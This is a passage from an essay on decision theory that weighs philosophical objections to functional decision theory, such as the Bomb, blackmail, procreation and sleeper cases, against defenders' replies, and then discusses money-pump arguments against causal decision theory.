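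So anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes needs a reason that doesn't come from the payoffs or the prediction. An obvious one is that the hitchhiker made a promise to someone who saved her life. In the comments on Schwarz's critique, he and a reader worked out a case with no promise. On Monday, Alice pays Fred the $20 she owes him for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't worked out beforehand that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her so much that she paid in full. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 with $10 and hands over $9 of his own wages. This is much less appealing than paying the driver, although the structure is the same, so part of the appeal of paying the driver probably comes from the promise and from gratitude.

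Schwarz also discusses a harsher version of the transparent boxes, in which he describes FDT as recommending one-boxing even when the box is visibly empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor considers only what the decider would do on seeing the million, so a follower of FDT who finds the box empty can take the $1,000 at no cost. Schwarz doesn't restrict the prediction in this way, and whether FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box only for people who would one-box *whatever* they saw, and is 99% accurate. One-boxing in both situations is then worth $990,000 on average, compared with $10,990 for one-boxing only on seeing the million. A follower of FDT who finds the box empty therefore leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

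In all these cases, the critics hold fixed what the decider can see and take her to be choosing an act, such as keeping $1,000. Defenders take her to be choosing her decision function's output for that observation, and they hold fixed only what doesn't depend on that output.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known counterexample to FDT is a case called Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A woman must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would take. If he predicted Right, he put a bomb in Left. If he predicted Left, he put nothing there. He is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and he has left a note saying that he predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. She is the last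 person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her again. (Some retellings have the bomb in Left when the prediction was *Left*. FDT would then advise taking Right, and there would be no puzzle.)

According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take Left. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100. CDT and EDT both tell her to take Right.

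The average costs of the two policies are:

- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × the value of her life
- Right: $100

Left has the lower expected cost unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. If her life is worth $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker's was, the expected cost of Left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Someone who valued her life above $10²⁶ could hardly justify the risk of crossing a road to collect $100. But once the woman has read the note and seen the bomb, she is comparing losing her life with losing $100.

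MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decider who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give her should choose the act with the most utility. Expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, and such a decider has none. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

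Several commenters pointed out that the hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays, since she knows that she is in the city and that paying will cost her $1,000. The principle therefore rules out FDT's advice where it is most attractive as well as where it is most repellent. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because paying is in her own interest can't use the principle against Bomb, though someone who thinks she should pay only because she promised still can.

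Another commenter attributed the objection's force to the horror of the example. People misjudge tiny chances of terrible outcomes, he said, and most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while taking Right costs $100. But a woman who has seen the notice of the fine must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Taking Left is no longer shocking, but it is still hard to see what she gets for the extra $900. The objection therefore doesn't depend on the horror, which only makes it more vivid.

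### Judging by the problem's own probabilities

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replies that a choice should do well under the probabilities that define the problem, before the decider has observed anything. The predictor in Bomb almost never errs, so under those probabilities people who would take Left do better than people who would take Right. He compares the woman choosing a box to a gambler who accepted excellent odds, lost, and then complained that the bet wasn't rational. The commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

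Both comparisons leave out the fact that the woman can still take Right, whereas the gambler and the passengers have nothing left to decide by the time they learn of their bad luck. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane is going to crash. Defenders can't justify boarding that plane by appealing to the safety of planes in general. To justify taking Left, they have to argue that her willingness to take it, even when she sees a bomb there, is what normally keeps the bomb out of the box. A passenger's willingness to board a doomed plane has no such effect on the safety of other planes.

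The same commenter has a better example, in which the bad outcome happens half the time, so defenders can't be accused of relying on a freak event. A reliable predictor offers a woman a bet on a fair coin. She gets $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses, but he will pay her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid him after a loss. She loses. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar, since paying will gain her nothing. But someone who would keep the dollar couldn't have collected the $2 either, so she gets nothing from such bets, while someone who would pay makes 50 cents on average.

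MacAskill had seen Demski's criterion in draft and answered it with an example about choosing a sandwich. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by his earlier probabilities, yet he should obviously have the hummus.

Demski answers that the earlier probabilities should rank *rules* for responding to information. Suppose MacAskill originally thought it 70% likely that he would prefer avocado to hummus, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 and the other 4. The rule "have avocado whatever I find out" is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The rule "have whichever I turn out to like" is worth 10. So someone who follows the rule that ranks highest on the earlier probabilities will choose hummus if he discovers that he prefers it.

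This answers the sandwich objection and shows when the criterion disagrees with ordinary practice. What MacAskill would eat after discovering a taste for hummus has no effect on what happens if he discovers a taste for avocado, so he can ignore the possibilities he has ruled out. In Bomb, however, what the woman would do on seeing the bomb affects how likely she is to see one. Demski puts the point in terms of game trees, which represent a problem as a series of chance events and choices. One standard in game theory requires a player's plan to be the best from every point she could reach. Demski requires it to be the best only from the start.

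The answer doesn't show that the start is the right place to judge from. Demski says that a decision problem should always specify how people get into it, and Bomb does, so he takes his probabilities from the problem itself. But Bomb also specifies that the woman knows which of the possible cases is hers. MacAskill thinks that she should use this information to narrow down the cases she cares about, while Demski thinks that she should use it only to look up what her plan says. Demski acknowledges that, from MacAskill's point of view, his criterion "changes the problem".

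### What the simulated decider sees

Another commenter on MacAskill's critique noticed a gap in Bomb. The predictor ran a simulation, but MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated woman saw a bomb.

Suppose the simulated woman saw an empty Left box. She would take it, so the predictor would leave the real box empty. If the real woman finds a bomb there, he must have made a mistake, and her response to the bomb didn't influence his prediction. FDT then recommends taking Right, as CDT does. Her decision function has two relevant inputs, "no bomb" and "bomb", and only its output for "no bomb" affected the prediction. Taking Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't costs her $100 once in 10²⁴ cases. On this reading, Bomb is not a counterexample to FDT.

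MacAskill therefore needs the simulated woman to see the bomb and the note. The predictor can arrange this without circularity, even though the note reports the result of the simulation. He can show her a note that he hasn't yet decided to leave, watch what she does, and leave the real note only if she takes Right. Her output for the input "bomb and note" then determines whether there is a bomb, so FDT tells her to take Left.

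Some defenders add that a woman who sees the bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is disposed to take Left, her simulation always sees a bomb and the real woman sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she should be almost sure she is the simulation. If she is disposed to take Right, both see it, and she is about equally likely to be either. In the simulation, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real woman $100.

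Bentham's Bulldog, in his 2026 case against FDT, gives two replies. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The woman is conscious, so she then knows that she isn't the simulation. Second, decision theorists usually assume that deciders are self-interested, so even if she were the simulation, she would have no reason to care about a woman outside it losing money.

The first reply has little force. If being conscious led the real woman to choose differently, the simulation would predict her poorly, but the case stipulates that it predicts her well. If being conscious makes no difference to her choice, her choice and the simulation's still depend on the same function, which is all FDT requires. The predictor could also have worked out her choice with pencil and paper, in which case there would be no simulated woman she might turn out to be.

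The second reply is more serious, and the commenter who found the gap had already made a version of it. A purely selfish woman could reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, but if she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. UDT, the relative of FDT that the commenter had in mind, can't accommodate this reasoning because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was fine for an artificial agent but a problem for humans, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way.

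Another participant replied on the same page that even a selfish woman would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said she could still rationally take Right because she hadn't bound herself. The other participant accepted this.

The disagreement came up again in the comments on omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. One reader suggested that followers of FDT care equally about all versions of themselves, that followers of CDT care only about the one they find themselves to be, and that the dispute is therefore mostly about words. Wei Dai thought this explained why many people find such theories counterintuitive, but denied that the dispute was only verbal. He said that a follower of UDT can value different copies of herself differently, as long as her values don't change with what she observes. He also thought that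 selfish people can't just settle for CDT, because they would have an incentive to stop following it if they could modify themselves. Heighn objected that FDT doesn't specify what anyone should value. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a follower of FDT cooperates without caring about her twin at all.

Heighn is right about the twins, because the decider herself collects the $1,000,000. In Bomb, however, if she is real and there is a bomb in front of her, taking Left kills her, and the only people who gain are versions of her in possible cases where the predictor was right. The reader who raised the point said it was meant for cases like this, where one version suffers for the benefit of others. So FDT's advice in Bomb, unlike its advice in the twin case, has to assume that she still cares about cases she now knows are unreal.

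### Ransomware and blackmail

The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT in 2026 tries to make the advice in Bomb look familiar by comparing it to a case of extortion. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the extortionist has wasted her work and attracted the police. She therefore predicts each company's response before attacking, and encrypts the data and leaves a note only if she predicts that the company will pay. The case is the same as Bomb except that the predictor has a reason for her rule, because she is worse off if she attacks a company that refuses.

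Extortionists almost never attack companies that would refuse to pay, but in the rare case where one misjudges a company, that company loses its data to save $100. According to the proposal, this loss comes with the policy, and games often involve accepting a loss in one branch in return for gains in the others. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Responders who reject insulting offers lose money each time, but proposers who expect this make better offers. Critics judge the result in the one branch, while defenders judge the policy across all branches, and the proposal expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is right.

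The comparison makes the *policy* of refusing easy to understand, but a real company has other reasons to refuse. Paying may lead to more attacks, and other criminals may hear about it. A follower of CDT can count those effects and refuse too. MacAskill removed all such effects from Bomb by stipulating that the predictor is dead and the decider is the last person alive. If we remove them from the ransomware case as well, the company is choosing between losing $100 and losing its data, and it gains nothing by refusing, now or later. The advice to refuse then looks about as odd as the advice to take Left.

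Schwarz had already described blackmail with those effects removed. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain that he will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

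A commenter called James replied in 2022 that Schwarz had got FDT wrong, because its followers will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, and approaches a fraction *e* of those who wouldn't. Let *d* be the demand and *R* the cost of ruin. As policies, paying costs *d* and refusing costs *e* × *R*, so FDT recommends refusing when

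*e* < *d* ÷ *R*

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then under FDT a victim should refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Bentham's Bulldog uses a demand of $100, which raises the limit to one in 10,000. So James was right that "extremely reliable" covers cases where FDT recommends paying. But Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could also be accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1, and one such case is enough for his objection.

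A defender on LessWrong argued differently, saying that the case leaves open whether "you" are the real you or a hypothetical version in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that your decision whether to pay determines which. If you refuse, on this view, you are probably only hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He holds his existence and the threat fixed and chooses whether to hand over $1, while the defender holds neither fixed and chooses how the victim responds, both in the blackmailer's reasoning and in fact.

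Schwarz sees an advantage in being someone who refuses, but he would get it by changing what people want. If a proud man would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit, CDT tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. This explains why refusing can look admirable, but it doesn't help a man without such pride, for whom ruin is worse than paying $1.

### Procreation

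In Schwarz's next case, a woman is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT, so that his decision and hers are outputs of the same function. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist. She would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT she should have children.

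For illustration, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000, a life with them at $100,000, and never existing at $0. If there is a 99% chance that her father chose as she does, having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and not having them 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A follower of CDT treats her existence as settled, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and stays childless. With these values, FDT recommends having children only if the two choices match more than about 91% of the time. Schwarz mentions only a "significant" chance of not existing, which might not be enough.

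Some of Schwarz's readers thought the case was inconsistent. They argued that if the father faced exactly the same choice, he too must have had a father who faced it, and so on back forever. If the chain started somewhere, the first man in it had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied to one of them that his decider only has *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice. This seems to be enough, because her function's output depends on the evidence it receives, and the first man could have had the same evidence and been mistaken. He would then have made himself miserable without benefit, but the case would still be consistent.

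In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn maintains that the case is unfair because it singles out followers of FDT by specifying which theory the father followed. omnizoid had said that these followers could do better by following CDT and staying childless, and Heighn answered that the choice was whether to have children, not which theory to follow. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* reports that Heighn had also reversed the case. If the father followed CDT instead, a follower of FDT can stay childless and live happily, while followers of CDT would never have been born.

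Before the debate with omnizoid, Heighn had proposed a version that treats all deciders alike, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the decider. Followers of FDT then have children and live miserably, while followers of CDT have no children and almost certainly never exist. Heighn concludes that FDT does better.

The altered case does remove the bias, but a reader objected that the decider already exists, and that this is the one thing she can't be uncertain about. Heighn answered that if we assume she exists, we have also assumed that her father had children, and so, since she decides as he did, that she will have them too. That would follow if her decision were certain to match his. With a 99% match, a woman who exists and decides against children is possible, though rare, and she has the best life of anyone in the story. The critics hold her existence fixed when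 they ask what she should do, while Heighn lets it vary because, on Heighn's view, she is choosing the output that her father's reasoning and her own share.

Bentham's Bulldog presents a paradox in which he plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has already defected. The two were psychologically identical until they faced each other. Since the other player defected, he should defect too. But if he defects, they are running the same algorithm, so he should cooperate. And if he cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so he should defect. He assumes that he doesn't base his decision on the other player's, and he asks what he has most objective reason to do, regardless of what he knows.

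The paradox assumes that his present choice can determine whether the two functions match. If they do match, they return the same output for the same input, so supposing that his returns "cooperate" means supposing that the other person cooperated too. If the other person defected through a slip that didn't depend on their shared function, the defection is like the predictor's mistake in Bomb. Defecting would then have given him a better outcome, but he can't know that when he decides, and under FDT he should act on the probability of a match. The dispute is therefore about which facts to hold fixed, and FDT does not contradict itself.

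### Cutting off a leg

omnizoid's own counterexample, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, involves someone who is very likely to create people who will cut off their legs once they exist, without benefiting from it. Heighn restated it more exactly. A nearly perfect predictor creates only those people who he predicts will cut off their legs. They would most like to exist with their legs, would next prefer to exist without them, and would least like not to exist. omnizoid accepted this reading, and Heighn accepted that a follower of FDT would cut off her legs.

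Bentham's Bulldog (also known as omnizoid) gives a new version in his 2026 essay. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates a woman to find out whether she will cut off her leg thirty years after waking, which would be painful and bring her no benefit. He wakes her only if he predicts that she will. Waking up is very good for her. According to FDT, she should cut off her leg when the thirty years are up.

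This version is a stronger objection to FDT than Procreation is, because the woman had a life before she fell asleep, so we don't have to compare a life with never having existed or ask who would have missed out. If waking is worth $1,000,000 to her and losing the leg costs $300,000, a woman who would cut it off gets 0.999 × $700,000 = $699,300 on average, and one who wouldn't gets 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. FDT would recommend cutting even if losing the leg took away nearly all of the value of waking.

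It is also harder on FDT than Bomb in one respect, since defenders can't say that the case almost never arises.

| Case | What she knows when she chooses | What FDT tells her to do | How often followers of FDT get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | The million is there | Leave the $1,000 | 99% of the time |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is in the city | Pay $1,000 | 99% of the time |
| Bomb, if the simulation sees a bomb | The bomb is in Left | Take Left | Once in 10²⁴ cases |
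| Blackmail by a very reliable predictor | The threat has arrived | Refuse to pay | Only when the blackmailer errs |
| Procreation, with Heighn's figures | She exists | Have children | 99% of the time |
| The sleeper | She woke thirty years ago | Cut off her leg | 99.9% of the time |

In Bomb and blackmail, the predictor inflicts something bad on people who would give in, so followers of FDT rarely have to carry out their policy. In the other cases, the predictor gives something good to people who would make a sacrifice afterwards, and followers of FDT nearly always make that sacrifice. They can't appeal to Demski's gambler here, because the woman with the saw hasn't been unlucky. But they can dispute that she cuts off her leg "for no benefit" by saying that the benefit was waking up and that she has enjoyed it for thirty years.

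Bentham's Bulldog answers that the chance that she is awake is already 100%, so nothing she does can make it more likely. A follower of CDT says the same about the rescue at the cash machine. The sleeper's case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of the rescue and a leg in place of $1,000. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because her rescue depended on it has to agree that the sleeper should cut off her leg, as long as waking was worth enough to her. Someone who wants the hitchhiker to pay and the sleeper to keep her leg can say that the hitchhiker owes the driver money, while the sleeper owes nobody a leg, but FDT doesn't use that reason.

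Heighn thinks the critics overlook that a decision procedure makes its decision more than once. It also made the decision in the predictor's head, where deciding to keep the leg would have prevented everything that followed. omnizoid replied that people make decisions only after they exist, even if those decisions influence whether they exist. The two agree about every event in the story, including the predictor's calculation and its result, but disagree about whether the woman holding the saw should treat that calculation as part of what she is now deciding.

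## Does earning more show that a decision theory is correct?

Followers of FDT usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard such earnings as the main reason to accept their theory. They call this the argument from utility. In a passage that *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes, they say that everyone in the debate would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were instead one that parents had to hide from their children in case it made them worse off.

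MacAskill replies that the theory he would hope his daughter follows depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. If he could see what was in her opaque box and she couldn't, he would hope she followed CDT and took both boxes.

The gene example works only because parents hope for good news about their children, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT's practice of judging acts by whether they would be good news. They would do better to ask which theory a parent should *teach*. Teaching a girl EDT doesn't change her genes and may lead her to give up a harmless pleasure. Teaching her to one-box before a psychologist studies her has the same effect as the binding commitment that even CDT recommends. But if the psychologist has already studied her, a causal decision theorist will say that it is too late for this to help and that the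 parent should teach her to take both boxes.

### Fair problems

Causal decision theorists usually explain the one-boxers' wealth by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward irrationality. They imagine a rule that tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Followers of this terrible rule would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everybody else, but that would not be a good reason to adopt it.

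They therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. In a fair problem, the decider's beliefs are accurate, and her payoff depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand, not on how she reaches her decision. The alphabet problem is unfair by this definition, but they say Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will predictably one-box, whatever her reasons.

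Suppose the predictor scans a woman's brain and discovers that she follows CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be unfair to punish her for that. But a predictor might also use her theory to work out what she will do. The two predictors would act differently if she followed CDT but had bound herself to one-box. A predictor who cares about her choice would fill the opaque box, and one who objects to her theory would leave it empty. The distinction also matters for followers of FDT, who should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 if someone fills the opaque box for all of them regardless of what FDT recommends.

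Even a problem that rewards people strictly for their acts can be rigged against followers of one theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which a player loses if she does the same thing as a copy of a particular FDT follower. That follower always loses when she plays, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think her result should be compared with a CDT follower's result in a game against a copy of himself, but they know of no general method for finding the matching game.

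Schwarz doubts that anyone can define fairness without favouring a particular decision theory. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, EDT will often earn more than FDT in fair problems. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the decider doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares need a meaning of "depends" on which the contents of the box count as part of the decider's behaviour. Their theory supplies one, but a critic has no reason to accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like a formal criterion of fairness but don't have one.

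### The same situation or a whole life

It also matters whose earnings we compare. The results below are for Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent boxes, with a predictor who is 99% accurate.

| | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the million | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sees that it is missing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over all players | $11,000 | $990,010 |

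Among people looking at the same boxes, followers of CDT never do worse than followers of FDT and sometimes do better. But across everyone who enters the game, followers of FDT earn ninety times as much, because they see the million far more often.

Schwarz thinks the second comparison makes sense if we are asking what kind of agent an engineer should build to collect the most utility over the agent's lifetime. But he says the engineer would be wise to avoid FDT in a world where somebody gave worse options to agents that follow it. A reader replied on his blog that this doesn't count against FDT, because no theory can protect its followers from being punished for following it. That seems right, but the reply relies on the distinction between fair and unfair problems, which Schwarz says nobody has drawn neutrally.

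Schwarz prefers to judge whether a theory is *correct* by how well its followers do across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove this is the better test. Defenders of FDT will object to ignoring how the problems came about, since a person often faces an easier problem because of how she decides.

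### Acts and decision procedures

MacAskill thinks the argument from utility confuses a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging acts, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing them. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. She needs rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early on. Similarly, a utilitarian judges an act by the well-being it produces, but may do more good by following simple rules against lying than by calculating each time.

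MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. He says that when Yudkowsky and Soares praise the earnings of people who follow FDT, they are judging procedures, so they haven't shown that the other theories misjudge any act. He adds that they haven't found the best procedure either, because no human brain could do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment. He is glad that his own brain mostly uses rough heuristics.

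He also complains that "more utility" changes its meaning from page to page. It can mean earnings per follower, average earnings if a problem is repeated, or earnings in possible cases other than the decider's own. Demski's test, which uses the probabilities at the start of the problem, would give the phrase a single meaning, though Demski says the test doesn't yet cover several players or uncertainty about logic.

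MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to everything we might assess. On this "global" CDT, the right act, character, rule or disposition is the one that maximises expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to one-box is best before the psychologist examines the decider, because it leads the psychologist to fill the box. Once the psychologist has gone, the best act is to take both boxes. A one-boxer therefore has the right disposition but does the wrong thing because of it. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the disposition and the act are different things.

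Global CDT lets a causal decision theorist accept all the figures showing that one-boxers end up richer. He can attribute the $1 million to the decider's disposition when the psychologist examined her, and only the last $1,000 to her choice. Global CDT is less helpful to someone who is standing in front of the boxes and wants advice. It recommends that she take both boxes now, but she can't reliably do that and also have the one-boxer's disposition, because a good psychologist would have noticed.

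### Theories that recommend their own replacement

People who follow CDT would often be better off, by their own standards, if they stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a victim's secret. Publication would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each, and once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of those who would refuse. Victims who would refuse therefore lose $900 on average, while those who would pay lose $1,000. Followers of CDT pay when they receive the demand, but before the prediction they would have given up to $100 to be bound to refuse.

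A follower of FDT refuses to pay without being bound to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even after receiving the blackmail letter, she wouldn't want to become a follower of CDT temporarily, because a decision function that returned "switch and pay" would attract blackmail. They say they know of no fair problem in which FDT recommends its own replacement.

However, a follower of CDT who could change her decision rule would not switch to FDT. Suppose she can make the change tonight. One psychologist has already studied her, and another will do so tomorrow. Each will give her a Newcomb problem with the usual payoffs. Changing her rule can affect only the second prediction, so she will choose a rule that two-boxes for the first psychologist and one-boxes for the second. Some writers call this rule "son of CDT". It earns $1,001,000 on average from the two problems, while plain CDT earns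 $22,000 and FDT earns $1,980,000. She could see those averages and still think it pointless to one-box for the first psychologist.

Self-endorsement doesn't establish much by itself. A rule that picks the alphabetically first option endorses itself whenever the options are "keep" and "replace". A theory can also recommend replacing itself and still be true. If someone burned followers of FDT at the stake, as MacAskill imagines, FDT would recommend that they adopt another theory if they could. Any theory that takes consequences into account will recommend replacing itself in some circumstances.

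Still, CDT recommends its own replacement in cases that look much less contrived, where the predictor cares only about the choice. MacAskill can reply that global CDT predicts this, because the best procedure needn't be the criterion itself. That reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that someone who has found the correct theory can simply follow it.

### Bets that lose money

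A causal decision theorist who two-boxes can say that she did as well as she could with the boxes she was given. That excuse is harder to make if she could have walked away without losing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT's treatment of predictors could make its followers exploitable, and they describe a case in which a follower turns down a bargain. In the Damascus story, Death has predicted a man's movements. The man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that gives him a 50% chance of escaping, and escaping is worth $1,000,000 to him. If he follows CDT, he declines, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so one city or the other always seems to offer him at least a 50% chance for free.

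Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe how a seller could profit from what they see as the same mistake. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. The buyer and seller both believe her predictions are 75% accurate.

If he buys a box, there is only a 25% chance that it has money in it, so on average he loses

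$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

He should apparently keep his dollar, as EDT recommends. But CDT uses his beliefs about the boxes before he takes his own choice into account. Suppose he thinks it 50% likely that she predicted he would buy the first box, 30% the second and 20% neither. The first box is then full with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the second with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. His expected gain from buying the second is 0.7 × $3 − $1 = $1.10, so he buys it.

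The buyer would still buy a box if he started with different beliefs. The seller always fills at least one box, so the probabilities the buyer assigns to each box being full must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. That box looks worth at least $0.50 more than its price. As soon as he has paid, he can work out that the box he chose is probably empty, and he regrets buying it.

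Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a stage that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to declining on Tuesday. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. CDT's recommendation on Tuesday seems to be at fault, because a follower of another theory would also pay on Monday if he expected to follow CDT the next day.

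This example avoids much of the argument about fairness. Anyone can design a problem that pays people for following a favoured theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that such a problem doesn't make people volunteer to lose money when they could leave with what they had. The example doesn't favour FDT over EDT, though, since both would leave the boxes alone.

### How causal decision theorists respond

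The seller can profit even if the buyer is hard to predict. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. He will still expect to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of the boxes, but he will lose 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost against human players. If the buyer is a computer program and the seller knows his code, she can predict him perfectly.

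The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing one, and the seller could empty both boxes if she saw him do it. He could also try following the plan that he would have committed to on Monday. That avoids the $0.20 fee but not the original sale, which has no earlier stage at which he could have committed to a plan. Following such plans also makes trivial events matter. Suppose that someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On this approach, she should one-box if Thursday counts as the start of the problem and two-box otherwise.

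Oesterheld and Conitzer take a more favorable view of a version of CDT for people without definite probabilities. A buyer who follows it considers several sets of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them. He therefore treats each box as empty and declines to buy, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that defenders of orthodox CDT must either make a substantial change of this kind or give up two-boxing.

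Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that his kind of CDT recommends buying. On his view, an option must look best by the decider's beliefs *when she chooses it*. Buying either box fails this test because choosing it makes the other look better. Declining also fails, because someone who is sure to decline should expect both boxes to be full. She should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the indecision will end, the buyer will do well on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

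If the seller *can* foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that not buying is intuitively better even then, but he could understand someone who said that no choice is rationally recommended. That view is a weak answer for a fully predictable buyer, and the argument is interesting because of his situation.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case of J. Dmitri Gallow's. A woman takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Whether or not she is going to swap, the next box holds $100 more than the one she first took, so CDT tells her to pay. People who swap usually end up $60 poorer, while followers of EDT keep their first box and break even. Schwarz replies that the predictor treats the two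 groups differently, by putting the debt in the first box of people who will swap. This revives the disagreement about Newcomb's problem, with one side objecting that the swappers were given worse boxes and the other saying that their own choices explain why.

Philosophers have also responded to two related cases from Jack Spencer. In one, which he devised with Ian Wells, a decider can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes. A predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in one box if he expects her to take the other, or $50 in each if he expects her to take the envelope. A follower of CDT always expects at least one box to be worth $50 or more, so she doesn't take the envelope.

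Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that the envelope appeals to people because they dislike risk, which CDT can accommodate. The decision-maker in his example weights each step up from the worst outcome by the square of its probability. If she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely for each box, a box gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $50 more. A box is therefore worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope.

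The same dislike of risk would sometimes protect the buyer from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. If he thinks each box is 50% likely to be full, he values buying one at 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and declines. But he will buy if he thinks either box is more than about 58% likely to be full. A seller who is right 90% of the time could also offer $9 instead of $3. The buyer would then value buying a box at $1.25 or more, but would lose 10 cents on average by doing so. His dislike of risk therefore makes him harder to exploit but doesn't correct his mistake.

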